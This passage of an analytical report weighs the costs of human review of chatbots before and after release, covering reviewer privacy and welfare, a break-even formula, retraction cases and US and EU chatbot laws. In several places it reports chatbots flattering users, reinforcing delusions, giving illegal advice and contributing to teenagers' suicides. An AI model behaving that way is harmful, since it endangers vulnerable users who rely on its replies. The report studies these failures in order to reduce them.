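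Contractors who rate replies usually need less detail than crisis reviewers. They can judge most replies without knowing the user's town or history, so the firm could leave the summary out unless the reply depends on it. A crisis reviewer may need both the town and the history to send help to the right place.

### The duty to tell users

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after he published. Two competitors are somewhat clearer. According to Constantin, Google's Gemini includes a line saying that people review some saved chats, and Anthropic says it uses human review to improve its models only for users who turn on a setting.

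When companies collect people's data, European law requires them to say who will receive it. Constantin thinks that the EU's highest court settled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that this includes contractors who can't identify anyone. An EU agency had passed people's comments to a consulting firm under code numbers instead of names. The court held that the duty to inform applies before any such transfer, and that it depends on what the collector can see, regardless of what the recipient can work out.

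The judgment did not concern OpenAI, and companies may name categories of recipients instead of each one. A reference to "service providers" in a privacy policy might therefore satisfy a court, but it would not tell an ordinary user much. A firm could put one sentence on the screen where people start a chat, saying that staff may read conversations to improve the product or when someone seems to be in danger. It could also let users opt out of having their conversations read for product improvement. Few people could then reasonably say they had been misled.

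Such a notice will lead some users in distress to write less. But they are likely to learn about the human reviewers anyway, and a user who learns about them from a news story on Project Lily has more reason to feel betrayed than one who was told on the first day.

### Showing staff only summaries

Firms can learn a good deal without anyone reading a conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that does this. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system drops any group with too few users, and staff see only the descriptions of the rest. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

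A system like this suits harm that builds slowly, such as a chatbot that often praises very strict diets. Staff could see that a group of such conversations exists and how large it is, and could have the model retrained. But the rule that protects privacy also removes the rarest cases. If one user in a million writes about self-harm in a private code, the summary won't fit into any group, and nobody will see it. The system can't help an individual either, because staff don't know who is in a group.

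A firm could open each flagged conversation to reviewers in stages. The reviewer would first see a short summary, then the passages that triggered the flag, and the full transcript only if the case was still unclear. The software would record each step so that a supervisor could see who was reading more than they needed. Reviewers would then not read the full conversations of many of the 500 people a day whose cases are false alarms, since a summary such as "the user is writing a crime novel" may be enough to close the case.

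A summary can also hide the danger. If it describes a real plan as a joke, the reviewer who reads it will probably make the same mistake, as the radiologists did when given wrong suggestions. The safety summaries OpenAI gives ChatGPT are not always accurate, and summaries for staff might be more or less accurate than those. A firm should therefore have reviewers read the full text of some cases they would have closed on the summary alone, and count how often they change their minds.

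### Working conditions

Summaries would also protect the reviewers. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, who labelled toxic text for OpenAI before ChatGPT's release so that software could learn to filter it. They read disturbing material, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Some told Perrigo that the work had caused them lasting mental harm.

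Evidence from social media suggests they were not unusual. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts. These were people in lawsuits, so the figures don't show how common such harm is among all moderators, but there are too many cases to dismiss.

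Reviewing chats is probably easier than moderating posts in one respect, since most chats are text and contain no video of a killing. It may be harder in others, because a crisis reviewer may never find out whether the person lived, whereas a moderator's job is done once a violent post is removed. Firms can also make disturbing pictures less upsetting by showing them small or in grey, but they have no equivalent for text such as a 15-year-old's farewell letter.

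Better working conditions for reviewers cost money, but they also help users. A reviewer who is paid by the case has a reason to hurry. One who leaves after six months takes away the kind of experience that made the best radiologists harder to mislead. Hourly pay, short blocks of the worst material and access to a therapist outside the company would all slow reviewing a little. In the example, a team of 12 that spent a tenth of each shift away from the screen would need one or two more people to read the same number of cases.

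## Is review before release cheaper than public retraction?

Better conditions for reviewers raise the cost of review, which a firm pays for every release, whereas a retraction may never happen. Managers can therefore reasonably ask whether it would be cheaper to release first and withdraw the product if something goes wrong.

### The break-even calculation

Review before release pays for the firm when the retraction costs it can expect to avoid exceed the costs of reviewing and waiting, or when

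F × k × R > C + D.

Review before release lowers the firm's expected costs if F × k × R is greater than C + D. F is the probability that the release has a serious flaw, k is the chance that review catches such a flaw, R is the firm's cost from a retraction, C is the cost of the review, and D is the cost of releasing later. Review breaks even when F equals (C + D) ÷ (k × R).

As an invented example, suppose the review costs $2 million and the delay $20 million, reviewers have a 50% chance of catching a serious flaw, and a retraction would cost $500 million. Each percentage point of probability that there is a serious flaw then adds $2.5 million to the expected savings from review, so review saves money on average if that probability is above 22 ÷ 2.5, or 8.8%.

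| Change to the example | Break-even flaw probability |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of serious flaws | 5.5% |
| Only releases that testers object to are delayed | 2.6% |
| A retraction costs $50 million | 88% |
| Only one serious flaw in four ends in a retraction | 35% |

Delay makes up $20 million of the $22 million, so a firm gains more from faster review than from cheaper review. In the third row, testers work while the firm prepares the rest of the launch, and the firm holds back only the releases they object to. They object to 23 releases in 100, as in the earlier example about vetoes.

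The fourth row weakens the purely financial case for review. If a retraction costs less than $44 million, a review with these costs and this success rate loses the firm money even when a flaw is certain. The last row drops the assumption that every serious flaw the reviewers miss leads to a retraction, since a firm may never learn of the flaw, or may leave the product online and add a warning.

None of these figures includes the harm to users. Suppose a serious flaw would contribute to 50 deaths, each valued at $10 million as in the escalation example. Adding this $500 million to the cost of a retraction halves the break-even probability, to 4.4%. The difference is greater if only one flaw in four leads to a retraction, because the flaw harms users whether or not the firm withdraws the product. The break-even probability is then 35% for the firm alone but 7% with users included. If the true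 probability of a flaw were 20%, the firm would save money by skipping the review, but the expected harm to users would far exceed that saving.

Such a sum should count compensation only once, because compensation moves part of the loss from the victim to the firm. Customers who leave for a rival are a loss to the firm but not necessarily to anyone else.

### The bill for review

Clinicians' time is cheap compared with the other figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of clinical and counseling psychologists at about $96,000 in 2024, or $46 an hour, and psychiatrists earn well over twice as much. OpenAI's account of its work with more than 170 clinicians in 2025 doesn't include their hours or fees. If each had worked 40 hours at $200 an hour, the bill would have been about $1.4 million, or roughly one hour of OpenAI's revenue that year, which was reportedly about $13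 billion.

Looking for very rare failures costs more. In the earlier example, testers needed 25,000 hours of reading to look for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. That comes to $1.2 million at the median psychologist's pay and $5 million at $200 an hour. So a $2 million budget is realistic for a serious review, but not for one in which psychiatrists read everything.

Review after release is much more expensive because it never stops. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, reviewers needed about 1,220 eight-hour shifts a day to read the cases the two filters sent them. At $60 an hour, this costs about $586,000 a day, or $214 million a year. For a product with a billion users, that is about 21 cents per user per year. A large firm can afford this, but a start-up with the same share of dangerous conversations and little revenue per user may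 not be able to.

### The price of a few weeks

The cost of delay depends on what the firm would have gained from the new version in the meantime. Suppose a firm earns $20 billion a year and an update will raise its revenue by 1%. Each week of delay costs about $3.8 million, and five weeks cost about $19 million. If the update brings in no extra money, the firm loses little beyond the time of the people waiting to launch it.

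Delaying a release can also turn out to have no downside. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and held back the April 2025 GPT-4o update, users would have stayed on the version that the rollback restored.

Small firms lose less revenue from a delay but may be less able to survive it. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), which describes its chief executive's sworn declaration to a bankruptcy court. A $2 million review would have cost about as much as the company lost in a week, but a two-month launch delay would have used up $16 million to $18 million of its cash. A firm in this position has a strong reason to release early and is unlikely to have money left to compensate the people it harms.

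Managers may worry most that a competitor will launch first. The cost of that is hard to estimate, and the worry is a weaker argument against review if every competitor has to review its products too.

### Six retractions and near-retractions

The cost of a retraction is the most uncertain term in the formula. Companies have withdrawn anything from the answers for a couple of search queries to an app's main feature.

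| What happened | How fast | Visible cost to the company or city |
|---|---|---|
| Google paused Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | About three weeks after launch | Six months without the feature |
| OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Four days after the rollout began | Bad publicity, but continued growth |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | 13 months after the first lawsuit over a child's death | Settlements on undisclosed terms, lost young users |
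| Google removed AI answers about liver tests, January 2026 | Within nine days of a newspaper article | Very little |
| xAI limited Grok's editing of photos of real people, January 2026 | About two weeks after the surge in abuse | Lawsuits, investigations and temporary blocks in three countries |
| New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online with a disclaimer, 2024 | Within days of press reports | Very little at the time |

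Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users posted pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. The company had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. A tester could have found the problem by asking for a German soldier in 1943, so testing would probably have caught it and cost very little. The feature returned in late August, at first only for paying users, but the rest of Gemini kept working in the meantime. By late 2025 Gemini had more than 650 million monthly users. It might have grown faster without the episode, but the episode clearly did not drive the public away permanently.

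The health answers were harder to check in advance. The Guardian reported on January 2, 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, gave misleading medical information. One summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with factors such as age and sex, so a seriously ill person might have thought a result was normal. By January 11, Google had removed the summaries for two questions about liver tests, but the Guardian found that slightly different wording still produced them. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the newspaper's examples and found that the information was often not inaccurate. Google evidently had clinicians who could have reviewed the answers to the most common questions about blood tests in advance. They couldn't have read the answer to every medical question, so k is probably well below one for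 this product.

With Grok, the harm was easy to predict. In late December 2025, large numbers of users on X began asking it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On January 9, xAI restricted image editing on X to paying users, and on January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. At the estimated rate of about 270,000 images a day, even a one-day delay in responding mattered a great deal. The scandal did not seem to deter investors, as xAI announced on January 6 that it had raised $20 billion.

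New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online after journalists found that it gave wrong answers. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions about city services, but it contradicted the city's own policies on basic topics (Stanley and Lettie, 2024, *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*). For example, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city added a disclaimer and described the launch as a period of testing. This cost the city very little, but a business owner who followed the advice could face a fine and a waiter could lose wages. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down to save money.

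A single wrong answer may also cost very little in court. Stanley and Lettie recount how Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's refund rules, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars. It would take tens of thousands of such claims to justify the $22 million review in the example.

### Character.AI's ban, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI's history suggests, but does not prove, that a firm can save its business by reviewing its product early. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Families then sued it over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, regulators began to investigate, and in October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. A year later it filed for bankruptcy.

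Character.AI partly blames its legal troubles for its bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators also scared away investors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which some of the families had also sued, agreed to settle several cases. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't calculate the legal bill.

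But the company was losing a great deal of money anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report of the chief executive's declaration, says Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company considers the business unsustainable even without the legal problems. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company owed more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs.

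The ban on open-ended chat for minors does not seem to have ruined the company either. Monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban was due to take effect. Much of the growth came from advertising, introduced only in mid-2025, so revenue might have been higher still without the ban. It is unclear whether the app lost users. The Kentucky Attorney General put its monthly users at over 20 million and the bankruptcy declaration puts them at about 12 million, but the two sources may count users differently.

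A rough estimate suggests that losing the minors may even have saved money. With 12 million monthly users, the company earned about 44 cents per user in August. Between January and August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about 58 cents per user per month. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the holders of 2.1 million US accounts had said they were under 18. If those accounts had been average, keeping them would have brought in about $0.9 million a month and cost about $1.2 million in computing. Many of the accounts were probably inactive, and some of the computing had nothing to do with chats, so this shows only that the lost revenue was probably modest.

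In December 2026 Character.ai announced a winning bid for its platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, plus a $20 million bid from Disney for a licence and certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million. A court still had to approve the sale. The two bids together are about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The 95% drop does not measure the cost of poor review, because much of what investors had valued was already gone after Google hired the founders in 2024 and paid a reported $2.7 billion in the same deal.

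The case also shows that a retraction may not last. The ban on open-ended chat was voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse it. Character.AI says that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the new owner. This protects those children's privacy but doesn't require the owner to keep new under-18 users out.

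### What a fall in the share price measures

People who want a large figure for the cost of a retraction often use the company's share price. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error, and Stanley and Lettie treat the 8% fall in the company's shares as a measure of the damage to its reputation.

The 8% fall in Google's share price erased about $100 billion in market value, far more than one mistake about a telescope could plausibly cost. Microsoft had shown its new AI search engine the day before, and Google's presentation on the day of the fall disappointed many investors, who were probably revising their view of who would win in AI search. The shares had returned to their earlier price by May.

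Gemini's images of people are a similar case. Google announced on Thursday, February 22, 2024, that it was pausing the feature, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, hardly moved that day or the next. Over the weekend, critics turned to Gemini's written answers and to whether Google could compete in AI. On Monday, Alphabet's shares fell by about 4.4%, and the company lost roughly $80 billion in value. The price recovered in about three weeks.

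Using such a figure for R would distort the calculation. If a retraction cost $80 billion, the $22 million review would pay for itself at a flaw probability of one in 1,800, and a firm should review almost everything. A better estimate would subtract the movement of the market and of competitors' shares, then average over many incidents. Even that would measure what investors expect to lose, which includes harm to users only if investors think the firm will have to pay for it.

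### The claim that late fixes cost a hundred times more

The formula leaves out the cost of repair because the firm has to repair the flaw either way. That omission would be serious if a defect found after release cost a hundred times more to fix than one found early, as engineers often say it does.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation of the claim to one 1981 book and related work by its author. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. One later report listed nine sources for the claim, but only that book used data from real projects.

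They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the time they spent on more than 47,000 defects. An error made while writing code took a median of 10 minutes to fix when the programmer found it in review and 13 minutes in system testing, near the end of the project. The only statistically significant increase was for errors made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix at the earliest review and 24 minutes in a later test.

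Most of these projects were small, and all used a method that emphasizes early reviews. More importantly, the data end before delivery, so they don't cover defects that customers find. Menzies and colleagues mention workshops where engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as early on, but nobody can check the underlying figures. The claim may therefore be true of some released software, but it isn't general enough to give a firm a reliable cost ratio.

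Developers can often repair a chatbot quickly, as OpenAI's one-day rollback of the April 2025 update shows, and the repair may take no longer after a month than on the first day. But the number of people exposed grows until the flaw is fixed. A chatbot that gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, like the one in the earlier example, will have given 30,000 after a month.

### Failures that never become public

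To use the formula, a firm also needs to know how often its releases have serious flaws. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in a year and withdrew one of them. That observed rate of 20% is well above the break-even point in the example, but a sample of about five updates is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

Collecting more cases has limited value because outsiders can count only the failures that became public. A firm may fix a flaw quietly or never notice it, and users with a delusion rarely complain that the chatbot agrees with them. The known cases make serious flaws look rarer than they are, which lowers estimates of the average loss per release. They also make the typical flaw look more expensive than it is, which raises those estimates, because the news covers lawsuits and scandals but not cheap fixes. Dividing the total known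 losses by the number of all releases would still give a lower limit on the average loss per release, which is useful for deciding how much to spend on review.

Successful reviews are even harder to see, because journalists have nothing to report when testers find a flaw and the firm fixes it before launch. A firm can record the flaws its reviewers find and estimate what each would have done after release. It would then have figures for F and k that nobody outside the firm could produce.

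Public evidence suggests that retractions have done little damage to large firms' businesses. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 500 million in March 2025 to 800 million in October, despite the April rollback. Google's search business did not depend on the two answers about liver tests that it retracted. A large firm that counts only its own losses could reasonably conclude that releasing first is cheaper, at least until courts make it pay for more of the harm. The main reason to review before release is to protect users.

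### Deaths and other harm that a retraction can't undo

In publishing, an editor can retract a false article and readers can change their minds, but by the time a company restricts a chatbot, the chatbot may already have influenced someone to do something irreversible. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother sued that October. Nolan (2025) reported from the company's announcement that open-ended chat for minors was due to end on November 25, 2025, 21 months after his death. The company's bankruptcy declaration describes the restrictions as taking several months. The ban may still protect other children.

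The formula can include a death as a sum of money, as the example did, but it treats a loss and a delay alike, even though a firm that waits can still release next month and one that causes a death can't undo it. Waiting is therefore worth more than the formula suggests when the firm expects to learn something in the meantime. If no one runs tests during the delay, the firm learns nothing and users gain nothing.

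Retracting a release quickly reduces harm only when the harm is slow or widespread. It helped with Grok's images, which accumulated by the hour. It would have helped Allan Brooks if OpenAI had noticed his three-week delusion in the first week. It does much less for a suicidal user who gets one dangerous answer on the night of the release.

### People attached to what the firm withdraws

A retraction can itself harm users. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users regarded GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In late January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people, and they were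 probably much more attached to GPT-4o than the average user.

The distress of users who lose an AI companion can resemble grief. For a study published in 2024, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Some were indifferent, while others described the loss as the death of someone they loved. Even a change of model can feel like a loss. When Character.AI replaced several models that users liked, one user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized". These accounts come from people who chose to speak about their feelings, so they don't show how common such grief is.

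Keeping a harmful model because users would miss it would be a mistake. OpenAI's clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 handled emotional reliance better than GPT-4o, so the people who missed GPT-4o most may also have benefited most from leaving it. But how a firm withdraws a model matters. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. Character.AI gave teenagers nearly four weeks' notice and set a daily time limit before the cutoff. They kept access to other parts of the app, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Character.AI's bankruptcy announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), also directed users to support resources.

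If a dangerous product stays up during a notice period, each extra day exposes every user to the flaw. A firm could remove the dangerous behaviour at once, leave the rest of the product running for a few weeks, and let users save their conversations.

Users' attachment to a model is also a reason to review it before release. Before release, no users have become attached to it. Afterward, the number of people who would be hurt by its withdrawal grows the longer it stays available. After a year, a firm may have to choose between two groups of vulnerable users, those the model harms and those who depend on it.

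### People with no other support

The best argument against delay is that some people have nobody else to talk to. Therapy is expensive and waiting lists can last months, while a chatbot is available at any hour. K-12 Dive cites a Common Sense Media survey in which one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social purposes, including emotional support and practising conversation. If such a product helps them, delaying it withholds that help, and the people harmed by the delay will not appear in any lawsuit.

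There is some evidence that chatbots can benefit users. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have recovered anyway. Heinz and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence from a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Over four weeks, participants with depression who used it improved considerably more than those on a waiting list.

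The formula can include this by adding the value of the help users lose during a delay to the cost of that delay. Suppose a new version would prevent five more deaths a week than the current one. A five-week delay would then result in 25 more deaths, or a loss of $250 million at the earlier value per life. If a flawed release would cause 50 deaths, the break-even probability rises from 4.4% to 54%, and the firm should not wait five weeks unless it thinks a serious flaw is more likely than not. If the review took only one week and that week's delay also cost the firm $4 million, the break-even probability would fall to about 11%.

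This argument is much weaker for most releases, because users still have the previous version while an update is delayed. It is strongest for a new product where people have nothing similar, or for an update that fixes a known danger, rather than one that adds a more flattering personality or a better image editor.

A firm also needs evidence from testing before it can say that a product prevents deaths. Therabot's results came from a trial in which staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had said. People with no other support particularly need such checks, since nobody around them is likely to notice when a chatbot gives them bad advice.

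## Does any law require human review?

A large firm that counts only its own losses may find it cheaper to release before reviewing, so people who want review often want the law to require it. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a person to read a general chatbot's dangerous conversations, before release or afterwards, though several laws require something close to it.

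| Rule | What a person must do | Does it cover an ordinary chatbot? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | A licensed therapist approves AI treatment recommendations | Probably not, unless it offers therapy | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people can oversee and stop a high-risk system | Usually not | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Someone reconsiders certain automated decisions | Perhaps for bans, but not for replies | In force |
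| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints | Only if it is also an online platform | In force |
| Companion-chatbot laws in California (SB 243) and New York | Nothing specific | Often, depending on the definition | In force |
| California's Adam's Law | An outside auditor checks the company's procedures | Yes, if it admits children | Main duties from July 2027 |
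| US law on child sexual abuse material | The company reports what it knows about | Yes | In force |

### Approval by a therapist in Illinois

Illinois has the clearest requirement that a person approve what an AI system recommends. *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations "without review and approval by the licensed professional". They also may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

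This duty to review falls on therapists. A separate rule bars AI companies from offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. Hiring psychologists to check a sample of replies would not satisfy that rule, because the software would still be conducting the conversation, so a company's practical choice is not to offer therapy.

General chatbots may fall outside the act because their makers don't sell them as therapy. The act exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not "purport to offer therapy". The state could reply that the act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, and that a chatbot which advises a depressed user for weeks is providing such a service. I think the companies have the better argument, because the definition covers services provided for the purpose of improving mental health,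 and ChatGPT is a general-purpose product.

A company can therefore avoid the law by describing its product differently. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, the mental health chatbot, saw a message saying that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving other chatbots free to cause harm. Ash's maker has an obvious interest in saying so, but people in Illinois who are depressed can still use ChatGPT. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists a narrower rule in Tennessee, which since July 2026 has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. The rule doesn't require anyone to check the advice these systems give.

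Another clause in the Illinois act forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, it would stop a therapist from using a classifier to find the most worrying messages that clients sent over the weekend, even if the therapist then read them all.

### Oversight and appeals in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They do not have to check each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must usually confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

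Most consumer chatbots are not high-risk systems under the act, even if some of their conversations are dangerous, because the category depends mainly on a system's purpose. It covers listed uses, such as screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing asylum claims, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Companionship is not a listed use. Software that ranks emergency calls is listed, but a classifier that ranks a chatbot company's crisis conversations probably isn't, although it does much the same job.

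*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 and to regulated products from August 2, 2028. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could count as a medical device, and would then have until the later date.

Another part of the AI Act comes closer to requiring pre-release review of chatbots. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general models have had to test them by trying to provoke bad behaviour, document the tests and report serious incidents. But this duty concerns large-scale risks, and a company can have software run the tests.

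European law also gives people a right to have a human review some automated decisions after they are made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can demand that a human reconsider it. A chatbot's reply is rarely such a decision, but an automatic ban might be, particularly for someone who relies on the account for work.

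A company can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. If a chatbot company's reviewers nearly always followed the classifier when deciding whether to ban someone, a banned user could argue that the classifier had made the decision.

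Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires staff involvement more explicitly. If an online platform removes a user's content or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". But the law defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which covers X, where Grok posts public replies, but not a private chat.

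Both rights help people a company has acted against, so European law offers some remedy for false alarms but almost none for missed emergencies. If the classifier misses a user's emergency, the user has no decision to contest. Neither does the user's family if a reviewer dismisses the case.

### Crisis protocols that software can carry out

American states have passed laws that directly address users in crisis, starting with New York. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars a company from providing an AI companion unless the company makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* gives the effective date as November 5, 2025 and the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

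California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis line and to publish its details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law covers chatbots capable of "meeting a user's social needs", which plausibly includes ChatGPT. It excludes tools that people use only for purposes such as customer service or analysing information, so AI search answers are probably exempt.

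Software can satisfy both laws by recognizing a phrase and displaying a phone number. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and each of those messages might have met the requirement.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. California will publish the data. Like OpenAI's count of police referrals, the referral count will be hard to interpret because false alarms also raise it. Companies need not report how many cases a person read, how long cases waited for review or how many the software missed. According to a California Legislature analysis, earlier versions of the bill required third-party audits, which legislators replaced with self-reporting before the bill passed.

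Other states have passed similar laws. By June 2026, 11 states had chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all of the companion-chatbot laws require a protocol for suicidal users, and that those in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. Oregon's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes furthest towards involving experts. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources, the chatbot must respond further in a way that the company has developed with "clinical best practices and expertise", according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The law does not require a clinician to see the conversation.

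### Adam's Law

California passed a stronger law for children in September 2026 and named it after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From July 2027, before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children may use, it must assess the risks to them, document the assessment and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. This covers any update that materially changes how the chatbot performs, which would probably include one like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

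To meet the condition, a company only needs to have an assessment, and the law sets no standard for passing it. The company must describe its methods and name any outside experts it consulted, but it doesn't have to consult any, and no person has to read a test conversation. Only public prosecutors can enforce the assessment requirement, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can't sue under Adam's Law over a skipped assessment, but they can sue over harm from violations of the other main safety duties, including the crisis protocol.

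Under a California chatbot law, a company that "determines" that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to himself must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked, or give the child a streamlined connection to a crisis line. This is weaker than the requirement described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), which reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An earlier version of the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, required notice to parents with linked accounts within 12 hours. The final law requires notice "as soon as practicable", and only if the company chooses that option. Once a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed himself because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable.

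Adam's Law requires outside audits. A company needs its first audit by January 2029, or before it first offers the chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. It also needs one before any substantial change that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. Auditors must examine whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for its safety controls and power over them, which comes close to naming a person who can block a release. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032. Character.AI, whose app prompted some of the first lawsuits, brought in $5.3 million in its best month, or about $64 million at an annual rate, so a company of its size would be exempt until 2032.

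*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a New York law of October 28 that bans a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. A company could comply without hiring reviewers, but a court could shut down a chatbot that breaks the law. The threat of a shutdown gives the company a much stronger reason to find faults before release than a fine of $15,000 a day.

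### The bill that would have required a reader

California legislators also considered requiring human review. Under *AB 1988* (GovBuddy, 2026), a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or someone else would trigger a warning and a crisis line number. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the statements in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons.

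As a rough estimate, suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 2% of them are in California, and 0.15% of those show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025. That is 30,000 people. If a third of them make a second such statement within 72 hours, moderators have 10,000 conversations a week to review. At ten minutes each, this is full-time work for about 42 people, not counting false alarms and threats to others, and a company of OpenAI's size could afford it.

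The effect on users is harder to judge. A pause might interrupt someone who is talking himself into suicide, as the bill's sponsors hoped. But it would last until a moderator reviewed the conversation, so a slow team could leave a frightened person without a reply for ten hours. Users would also learn from the first warning that mentioning suicidal thoughts again would stop the conversation, and some would stop mentioning them. A deadline for the moderator would have shortened the wait, but users would still have had this reason to hide suicidal thoughts.

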